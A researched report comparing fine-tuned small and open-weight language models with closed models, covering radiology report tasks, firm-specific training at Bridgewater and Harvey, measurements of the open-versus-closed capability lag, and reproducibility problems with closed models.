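The F1 scores are so close that the number of mistakes is easier to interpret. The test reports contained 1,160 alert words, such as "fracture" or "tumor", that a model should have recognised as ruled out. BERT caught about 1,149. Rearranging the F1 formula gives its total mistakes, counting both missed words and words wrongly marked as ruled out, as 2 × 1,149 × (1/0.985 − 1), or about 35. The last column below repeats this calculation for the other models.

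| Model | What it had to learn from | F1 | Mistakes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4,200 reports labelled by a radiologist | 0.985 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat (closed) | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.974 | 61 |
| ALBERT | 4,200 reports labelled by GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.972 | 66 |
| ALBERT | 4,200 reports labelled by Gemma 4 | 0.970 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.957 | 99 |

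The best small model made a little over half as many mistakes as GPT-5.3 Chat. On average, the small models trained on at least 1,260 reports also did better than GPT-5.3 Chat, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Many of Gemma's mistakes came from shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis". It missed about 31 of the 169 words negated this way, while GPT-5.3 Chat missed about five.

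ALBERT, one of the small models, processed the 1,200 test reports in 57 seconds for one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80. But experts first had to label the training reports, which Weng and colleagues estimate at 63 to 126 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labelling would cost $6,300 to $12,600, enough to process roughly 350,000 to 690,000 reports with GPT-5.3 Chat. A hospital searching an archive of millions of reports would save money with the small model, but a clinic with a few thousand reports a year would not.

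The clinic could instead have a large model do the labelling. GPT-5.3 Chat labelled the 4,200 training reports for about $76, but ALBERT trained on those labels made nearly twice as many mistakes as the best model trained on the radiologist's labels. Labels from Gemma, which is free to download, were about as useful for training as those from GPT-5.3 Chat, even though Gemma was worse at the task itself.

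The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) trained three small models on four public datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were only prompted. The scores below are F1 percentages averaged over the categories.

| Task | Best small model | Best closed model | Small models, cost per million texts | Closed models, cost per million texts |
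|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News stories, four topics | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

These costs exclude labelling and training and assume the server is always busy. The small models also had 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples per task, far more than most hospitals could produce. The small models that Weng and colleagues trained on 42 to 840 labelled reports had no significant advantage over GPT-5.3 Chat. A small classifier is therefore a good choice for a fixed question with thousands of labelled examples. It can't draft a report, and each new question requires new labels and more training.

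### The same model at a second hospital

Weng and colleagues trained and tested their models on reports by the same 78 doctors, so their results don't show how the models would perform on reports written by other people. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, tested this with reports on PET-CT scans of lung cancer patients. These scans often reveal something unrelated to the cancer that still needs attention, such as a swollen aorta. Barlow and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 1,999 reports from a centre at St Thomas' Hospital in London. The model had to decide whether a report contained such a finding and copy out the relevant sentences.

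The model reached an F1 of 0.917 on 250 new reports from the same centre and 0.79 on 460 reports from the Royal Free Hospital, also in London. It misclassified about one report in 12 from the first centre and about one in five from the Royal Free. For the copied sentences, F1 fell from 0.754 to 0.522, though the scoring penalised some harmless differences, such as a missing heading.

Radiologists at the training centre put the most important findings first in their reports, while those at the Royal Free work down the body from head to legs. The Royal Free reports were also about 40% longer, and 62% of them contained a finding that needed action, against 42% at the training centre. Most of the extra errors were false alarms.

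Part of the drop may also come from how the reports were labelled. One doctor labelled the training centre's reports, and two labelled the Royal Free's. Before settling their differences, these two agreed well but not perfectly about what needed action, scoring 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of these decisions are a matter of judgement. For example, emphysema counted as needing action only if it was severe.

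An untrained model's scores would help to separate these explanations. If it also did worse on the Royal Free reports, that would mean those reports are harder, and only the rest of the drop would count against the training. Barlow and colleagues report no such scores. They also ran no closed models, because they wanted a system that kept patient data in the hospital, so the study can't show whether a closed model's performance would have dropped less with the change of hospital.

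*Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* gives a rough idea of how weak this Llama is without extra training. It tested whether several models could identify PET reports that describe highly active areas, an easier task than the one Barlow and colleagues set. Llama 3.1 8B without extra training was right 62.0% of the time and wrongly flagged about 110 of the 164 negative reports. OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini was right 99.7% of the time. A version of the same Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step reached 91.7%, a gain of almost 30 points from training that was not specific to radiology.

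Tests at a second site are rare. In their editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, Sufi and Mahmoud (2026) cite a review that found such tests in only 7% of studies on summarising medical text. They argue that the drop Barlow and colleagues measured is informative in itself, because reporting style matters even when a model performs well at its original site. A hospital that downloads someone else's trained model should probably expect a similar drop until it has tested the model on its own reports.

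### When general models catch up

A specialised model can also lose its advantage as general models improve. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights trained from scratch on financial and general text. By the end of that year, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 had scored higher on several of the same public tests.

In 2024, Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make the general model look worse than it is. With prompts chosen this way, the extra medical pretraining brought little gain, and the medical model was clearly better in only a small minority of comparisons.

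Later results mostly agree. Barlow and colleagues also trained OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 with additional medical training, on their PET-CT reports. It ranked in the middle of the models they tested, behind the ordinary Llama 3.1. They suggest that a model already trained on about 15 trillion tokens gains little from further training on medical text. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenBioLLM is based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

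Sacra's market research note *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports a similar case in law. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, dropped its custom legal model after general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it on Harvey's own benchmark.

Most of these disappointing results involve training meant to give a model the general knowledge of a field. The large gains in the experiments by Wolfe, Weng and Barlow came from training on examples of one task, labelled by one set of rules. Training a general model on every radiology textbook would not teach it that a certain hospital counts severe emphysema but not mild.

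### One firm's judgement

This difference suggests, in reply to the sceptics, that the gains from training on a single firm's own data should last longer than those from training on what a whole profession knows. The Financial Times made this argument in July 2026 with two examples, according to *Small but mighty* (2026), a summary of the article by the law firm CMS. In one, a hedge fund trained a model on its investors' judgements and cut errors by almost 30% at a fourteenth of the cost. In the other, a trained legal model matched the best closed models at an eleventh of the cost. Both sets of figures match accounts by the companies that did the work.

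The hedge fund is Bridgewater, whose researchers describe the experiment in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026 by Thinking Machines Lab, the company whose training service they used. The model had six tasks, such as deciding whether a news story would interest a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater first bought labels from outside contractors, and many were wrong. To find the errors, the researchers trained a model on these labels and had it classify the same documents. They sent a document to one of the firm's own investors only when the model's answer differed from the label.

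The base model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, averaged 44.8% accuracy before training and 84.7% after. Closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 50% with a plain description of each task. Better instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised them to the mid-70s, and the best, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The trained Qwen's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 21.8% for the best closed model, which is the cut of almost 30% in the newspaper's account.

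The 6.5-point lead depended on unusually skilled training. A standard form of reinforcement learning brought Qwen only to 73.5%, below the best closed model, and three refinements to the method produced the rest of the gain. A firm that bought the same service and used the standard method might have done better to write good prompts. The researchers don't say how many documents they used, or what the labelling and training cost. The one-fourteenth cost in the headline is for running the finished model. The Decoder pointed out that both companies have a product to sell.

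The legal example used a different source of training data, the model's own work. Fireworks AI, which sells training and hosting, had Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 attempt tasks from a public benchmark by Harvey. Each task asks for a piece of legal work, such as a report on the risks in a deal, and comes with a list of criteria. Fireworks kept the attempts that met the criteria and trained the model on them. It then tested the model on 100 tasks, counting a task as passed only if the work met every criterion.

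| Model | Tasks passed, out of 100 | Average share of criteria met | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, trained | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |

The trained Kimi passed one more task than Claude, a difference well within chance. With 15 passes out of 100, the true rate could lie between about 9% and 23%. Claude was still 3.5 points ahead on the average share of criteria met. Kimi already cost less than a twelfth as much to run as Claude before Fireworks trained it, and training made it slightly more expensive, so its cost advantage didn't come from training. CMS takes the one-eleventh figure to mean the cost of training a model, which would be far more than the $84 Fireworks spent on the run.

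So only one of the newspaper's two examples, Bridgewater's, involves a firm's private judgement. The researchers' one observation about how long the advantage might last is that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on their tasks and was only marginally more accurate. That is some evidence that general progress doesn't help much here, but it covers only two releases. To test the argument properly, Bridgewater would have to run the same tasks on each new closed model for a year or two and publish the scores.

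A later experiment by the same firm complicates the case for private data. Bridgewater (2026) trained Kimi K2.6 to turn plain-language questions into database queries. The trained model scored 88.55% on a corrected version of a public benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. The training data also came from a corrected version of that benchmark. Bridgewater attributes the gain to the corrections, so in this case accurate labels were enough, even without being secret.

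Harvey has also returned to training, this time with an open-weight model. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes a version of Kimi K3 that Harvey trained with Fireworks on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, using about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months. That is roughly 220,000 processor-hours, whereas Wolfe and colleagues needed 11 hours on a much weaker processor. Harvey reports that the trained model, Tenet, completed almost twice as many unseen tasks from Harvey's own benchmark as the original Kimi K3, a rise of 9 percentage points. On a companion set of 50 contract tasks, Tenet completed 20% more, but this 2-point rise is equivalent to a single task.

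Harvey used no customer data to train Tenet, so it is another attempt to train a model for a whole profession. Unlike the abandoned model, Tenet was trained to work through a long file of documents and draft the result. It is unclear whether the advantage from this training will last longer than the advantage from training on legal knowledge, since the next Kimi or Claude may be better at the task without special training.

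Harvey's closest test of firm-level training used an invented firm. Harvey and a company called Engram trained Alibaba's 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 on about 100 million fragments of text from made-up client files, so that it would look in the right places for precedents. The share of criteria met rose by more than 15%, and Harvey says the model was competitive with leading closed ones at a tenth of the cost per query. A real firm's files would be messier and would change every week.

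The strongest argument for the reply is that no outside developer can train on judgements a firm has never published. But the firm can also give those judgements to a closed model. Bridgewater's experts raised the closed models' scores by about 25 points just by writing down what they could explain. The labelled examples will probably stay useful for longer than any model trained on them, because the firm can use them again to train a better base model when one appears.

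### Tools and set-up

Some of the gains that companies attribute to training come from the software around the model, which controls what tools it has and how it reads files. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet scored 74.0% on a corporate-law test by the training-data company Mercor, while Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, scored 58.8%. Neither Harvey nor Fireworks used the test in training. But Mercor tested Kimi with its own software, while Harvey tested Tenet with Harvey's. When Harvey tested Kimi with the same software as Tenet, Kimi scored 67.5%. Training therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 15.2 points, and Harvey's software for the other 8.7.

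Harvey used the standard software for a second outside test, in which models negotiate contracts. Tenet scored 6.2 points higher than Kimi, which scored 49.3%. The results of the two outside tests agree fairly well once the difference in software is removed, so a gain of about 6 points on unfamiliar legal work is believable.

Software can also replace training. Fireworks had the open-weight GLM-5.1 do the legal tasks and let it consult Claude Opus 4.7 when it was unsure. It did so less than once per task on average. The pair passed 18 of 100 tasks, more than either model alone or the trained Kimi, at a cost of $368. A firm that can't send documents to an outside provider couldn't use this arrangement, because it sends part of the work to Claude.

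Reider, Döring and colleagues (2026), in *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation*, gave the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B a set of statistical tools and asked it, without any further training, to turn a factory's activity log into a working computer simulation of the factory. They kept everything on a local machine. Small manufacturers could use such simulations to find bottlenecks, but they rarely have anyone who can build one. The log came from a model factory with two shop floors, and the system processed three stretches of it in about two hours each.

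The system estimated how long each step takes with an average error of 7.9%. The complete simulations were less reliable. In one stretch of the log, only three of the 18 jobs finished, but all 18 finished in the simulation. The model had treated jobs that were still running when the recording stopped as complete, and had made new jobs arrive too quickly. The researchers estimate that changing fewer than 30 lines would have fixed each simulation, but a small manufacturer without a specialist would first have to notice the error.

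Reider and colleagues conclude that a local model can match cloud-based ones at this work. But they ran no closed model, relying instead on error figures from earlier papers, and they ran the system only once on each stretch of the log. Although the study is weak evidence about how a local model compares with a closed one, it is good evidence that a local model can do much of the job.

### What a fair comparison requires

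In Bridgewater's results, the trained Qwen's lead depended heavily on how the closed models were prompted. It led by about 35 points when they had a plain prompt, but by only 6.5 over the best closed model with expert instructions. An experimenter who spends weeks on training data and ten minutes on the closed model's prompt will mostly measure that difference in effort. The bias can also favour the closed model. Weng and colleagues refined their instructions on GPT-5.3 Chat and then gave the same text to Gemma, which may have lowered Gemma's score, although a brief attempt to adapt the prompt didn't help.

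The closed model should also be current, and it should receive the same training if its provider allows it. Of the experiments below, only Wolfe's did this, and its closed model gained about as much from the examples as the open-weight ones did. Without this comparison, readers can't tell whether an advantage comes from open weights or from the data. Providers don't always allow such training, and OpenAI is ending its self-service fine-tuning.

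| Experiment | Scored its model before training | Trained a closed model too | Tested on data from another source | Checked for lost abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | Not applicable | No | No | Not applicable |
| Barlow and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fireworks AI, Kimi K2.6 | Yes | No | No | No |
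| Harvey, Tenet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in law |

The last column matters because training a model for one task can make it worse at others. Wolfe and colleagues tested each trained Llama on the tasks it hadn't practised and found no general decline. Harvey likewise found that Tenet kept its scores on tests of legal knowledge. Neither check covers everything a user might rely on, and training can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

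One of Wolfe's other tests did find a loss. Models trained to answer questions about scientific papers were asked such questions without the paper, so the only right response was to decline. GPT-3.5-Turbo declined 93% of the time before training and 53% afterwards. Mistral fell from 70% to 38%, while Llama rose from 0% to 99%. A radiology department that has trained a model to fill in report templates could run the same check by leaving a measurement out of the dictation and seeing whether the model invents one.

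## Measurements of the general gap, in points and in months

Each new model release puts tests like these out of date, and few departments can afford to run new ones several times a year. Some researchers instead publish a general figure, usually the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. The figures from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers measure the gap.

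### From a score to a lag

To turn a score into a lag, take an open-weight model's score on a test and find the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the day the open-weight model came out, and T is the day a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Replacing D with a later date gives the lag on that date.

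*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) worked this out for the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026. It used the Progress Index, a single score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis estimates from many of its tests. The closed-model dates in the table come from subtracting Raschka's lags.

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that reached it first | Weights released | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
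|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 4 November | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 1 December | 175 days | 177 days |

Over 29 days, Kimi's lag grew by 29 days, although its score stayed the same. The leading open-weight model falls one day further behind every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so its lag is smallest on release day. Raschka's release-day figures are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The average lag over every day between these releases would be higher.

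The gap also depends on when a user could first get the model. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A customer who used the API immediately was 52 days behind the closed frontier, while a hospital that had to wait for the download was 64 days behind.

A lag in days doesn't show how much better the best closed model is. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on 3 December with 368, 31 points above Kimi, which was 14 points above Ergo. Closed developers took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's and at most 93 days to climb the next 31 points, so the number of days per point isn't constant. The best closed score also rises in jumps, one per release, so an open-weight model's measured lag can differ by weeks depending on whether it scores just below or just above one of those jumps.

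### When the index changes

Gaps in points are harder to compare over time because Artificial Analysis changes the tests that make up its Intelligence Index, a weighted average, from one version to the next. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 and the closed leader, GPT-5.5, at 60. In October, Willison reported 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi at 46 or 47 and the gap at 11 to 12 points.

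The index most likely changed between October and December, when Kimi's own score fell by eight or nine points. These figures may therefore not be comparable, though read in order they suggest that the gap halved and then roughly quadrupled. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, so pupils who sat different exams can be placed on one scale.

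### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has built a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from dozens of benchmarks. Its method paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in proportion to its capability, except near the bottom and top of the range. A logistic curve has this shape:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

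Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Models with scores on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model can share a scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

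Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 110, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% on the first and 98% on the second. A model with an ECI of 158 should score 69% and 99%. The same 8-point gap changes the score by 19 percentage points on the harder benchmark and by one on the easier benchmark, so a hospital whose task is like the easier one would barely notice the gap.

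Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, though its headline gave the figure as "around 3 months". The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in points averaged 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. There was sometimes no gap; for example, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka, by contrast, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

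The next estimate, from May 2026, was a gap of four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. It then averaged the daily lags.

The "not significantly better" rule is lenient towards open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that lost 94 times out of 100 would still have caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

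For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, just under the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi had not caught up with Gemini, so by 28 May it was at least 191 days behind, or a little over six months. But the likely range was 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini. Because these ranges overlap so much, the two models could count as level under the generous rule, and the gap would then be measured from a later closed model.

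The gap in points also fits the strict figure better. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. This study's six-month figure is therefore probably the better one to use for when a closed model was as good as today's best open-weight one, and the four-month figure for when the difference became clear.

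The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the October interval already included four months and Epoch AI had changed its method. It averaged over score levels in October and over days in May.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page doesn't list a newer general estimate. Mozilla read a gap of 5 points off the index on 1 September 2026. That would be about four months at 14 points a year, but it is one day's gap, not an average. For narrower areas, Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

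### Public and private tests

Epoch AI warns that its general estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions outsiders can't download. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by people who run one of the private tests, compared public and private results using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. It found that open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

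On most benchmarks, they set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka's figure for R1 is also 130 days, although he used a different index.

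Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so an untested model might have crossed a threshold before the first one on record. The writers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would have changed each result much, and dropped the data points where it judged that one would have. They then checked these judgements and overruled some, always to restore a data point. They also note that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky score. This favours whichever kind of model is tested more, usually closed models.

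The writers suggest that the difference arises because developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, train their models specifically to do well on the tests, or both. Either would raise public scores more than private ones. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation, which it calls plausible but not proven.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. Testers often send private questions to open-weight models through third-party hosts that promise not to store them, and a faulty host can lower a model's score. Some private questions have also reached closed developers. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the testers of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI send its questions to the closed developers' own APIs. If closed models gained from this, they crossed their thresholds too early, and the private gap looks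 longer than it is. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each account for two of the eight private benchmarks, so this could affect four of them.

Some errors in the public results favour open-weight models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, every open-weight result that was first to cross a threshold came from public or self-reported figures. The paper's own audit found that only six of the 17 benchmarks have scores from a single independent tester who ran every model in a comparable way.

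Of those six, the three public ones are science and mathematics exams, and the three private ones include unusual programming problems and long tasks. Open-weight models might be further behind on that kind of work even if every question were public. The measured gap was larger in reasoning than in other categories, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject. A benchmark with public and private halves of equal difficulty could separate them.

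It still seems likely that public tests overstate how well open-weight models perform. The lag changed in the same way on public and private benchmarks. It was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, which suggests that both sets measure something real. The claim that the lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks is much less certain.

A hospital's own reports are a private test, since no outside developer should have trained on them. The longer lag is therefore probably more relevant to a radiology department, and the shorter one to someone choosing a model by its scores on published medical exams. The paper speculates that the gap in real work is even larger, because the big closed developers learn from more business customers and depend less on benchmark scores, but it acknowledges that its data provide little evidence either way.

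### Looking back and looking forward

All these lags give the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match. A department thinking of waiting for a downloadable equivalent of Claude Fable 5.2 needs to know how long the wait will be, and nobody can measure that until an open-weight model reaches 368 on the Progress Index.

The two answers are the same only if the lag stays constant. If an open-weight model matches a closed model from four months ago, but open-weight developers need eight months to match today's best closed model, the backward-looking lag is four months and the forward-looking lag is eight. The LessWrong analysis uses the backward-looking lag because open-weight models have not yet reached the newest levels, so the forward-looking lag for those levels is still unknown. A forward-looking average for this autumn could include only the levels that open-weight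 models have already reached, which are the ones they reached quickly.

*How far behind are open models?* measures past lags differently from Raschka, however. A strong open-weight model can cross several thresholds on one benchmark in a single day, with lags measured from different dates. One reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro got a good official score on ARC-AGI-2. The reader estimated that the lag would be about five months for some thresholds and eight or nine for others, and one of the writers accepted this. The paper would count both lags, while Raschka would count only the shorter one, for the model's top score.

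The difference between the 8 to 10 months and Kimi's 93 days therefore should not be attributed entirely to private tests. The comparison between public and private benchmarks is safer because time was measured the same way for both.

To look forward, one has to assume something about the pace of progress. Mozilla's figures allow a rough attempt. They use measurements by the evaluator METR, which estimates how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla put the closed models' task length at 1.74 times that of the open-weight ones, and found that the closed figure doubled every 5.5 months:

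lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

This is the backward-looking lag. The open-weight models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would reach the closed models' present level in 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months. Both figures are uncertain, because Mozilla calls its calculation simplified and several stronger closed models have since replaced the one it cites, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

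### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed how badly such an extrapolation can go. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), he plotted the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. He then extended a line of best fit, which reached zero around 3 December 2026.

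On that day, Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind. Dborin had not believed the forecast either. In the same post, he repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures and found that the average lag was almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

The forecast therefore depends on the choice of measure. The 18 measures are not independent, because four are composite indexes and the coding index probably shares results with the separate coding tests on the list. Extending the straight line a little further would also put open-weight models ahead of closed ones, which nothing in the data supports.

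*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in August, argues against measuring the gap with a single trend line. It divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. Each era has its own benchmarks, because people design tests to distinguish the models of their day and lose interest once models can pass them. At the start of an era, one closed developer makes an advance and jumps ahead. The others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance.

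Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the benchmarks themselves, and ran each open-weight model on the kind of software and hardware in use when it was released. They found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. The three eras include only two halvings, which is a weak basis for predicting the lag in a fourth.

Their result is compatible with Dborin's flat average. They time how long open-weight developers take to match the first closed model of an era. By then the closed developers have usually released better models, so the lag behind the current leader can stay at several months even as each catch-up gets faster. On the LessWrong benchmarks, the lag was lowest when DeepSeek-R1 reproduced OpenAI's early reasoning models, which also fits the idea of cycles. Overall, the evidence fits a lag that rises and falls around several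 months better than one that shrinks steadily to zero.

### One department's gap

Few hospitals could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a department that wants to run a model in its own building should consider size first. In September, Mozilla used the Intelligence Index to compare the best open-weight models for different kinds of hardware. The best model of any size was three points behind the closed leader, the best that would run on one server was ten points behind, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 points behind.

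By these figures, a hospital loses far more points by running models on limited hardware than by using only open-weight models. For a department with one processor, the 23-point gap is the relevant one.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to a copy of the text kept by Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is over a year old, and the largest models have changed a great deal since then.

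The second difficulty is that a general index averages over fields. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter each of the current Intelligence Index. None of the index's nine tests is devoted to medicine. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, but leaves it out of the index.

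The overall score can hide large differences between these quarters. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. The same overall score therefore has different implications for a law firm and a physics laboratory.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets out separate indexes for several professions. The healthcare index gives 25% of its weight to medical knowledge, 25% to long projects with many files, and 15% to reasoning over fragmented patient records, and it has no coding tests. Dborin saw open-weight models gain most in coding, so an index that is one-quarter coding may well make the gap look smaller than it is for a hospital.

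Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models gave similar results. Kimi led in building the visible parts of websites and was almost level on terminal tasks. In professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a 92-point lead under its usual formula means judges would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla notes that companies that sell models ran most of these tests.

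Seven of the nine models in the oncology study by Zhang and colleagues have an ECI score, which allows a direct check of how well this general index predicts results in one field.

| Model | Access | ECI | Cancer guideline questions (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 158.2 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 156.6 | 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 152.6 | 0.372 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 149.9 | 0.325 |
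| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Closed | 149.1 | 0.318 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 146.7 | 0.230 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 146.6 | 0.322 |

The two models with the highest ECI came fifth and last of the seven on the cancer questions. GLM-5, which has the lowest ECI, beat four of the five closed models. This is partly because the marking favoured cautious models. This is one test with seven models, and ECI might better predict performance on other medical tasks. But a hospital that chose the model with the highest ECI, GPT-5.5, would have got one that did worse on these questions than either of the open-weight models.

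Headline estimates of the lag also leave out unreleased closed models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached Kimi's level earlier in private, and Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding a model back. A government estimating how far ahead the leading companies are should therefore increase the reported lag, but a hospital choosing a model doesn't need this adjustment because it can't rent an unreleased one.

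Not every task needs the most capable model. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* who had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 replied that he sometimes chose the smaller model for programming. It did much of the boring work, but he had to supervise it closely, so he still understood his own code. Similarly, a radiology department loses little by being a year behind if a small model already turns dictated findings into reports as accurately as its radiologists require, but even a two-month lag may be too long if the model misses left-right errors that a closed model would catch.

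## Repeated runs and attempts at replication

A hospital can rely on a model's test score only while the model stays the same, and researchers need other people to be able to repeat their published experiments. Closed models cause problems for both hospitals and researchers. Open weights remove some of these problems, but even a downloaded model can give different answers to the same question.

### The case against closed models in research

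Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research into how language models behave. They give three reasons.

Two runs under the same model name may not use the same model, which has been called the versioning problem. The provider may have updated the model, moved it to other machines or retired it between runs. If so, a finding applies only to the runs that produced it.

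The credit assignment problem is that users can't tell whether a change in a hosted product's answers comes from the model or from another component, such as the product's hidden instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with altered hidden instructions. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

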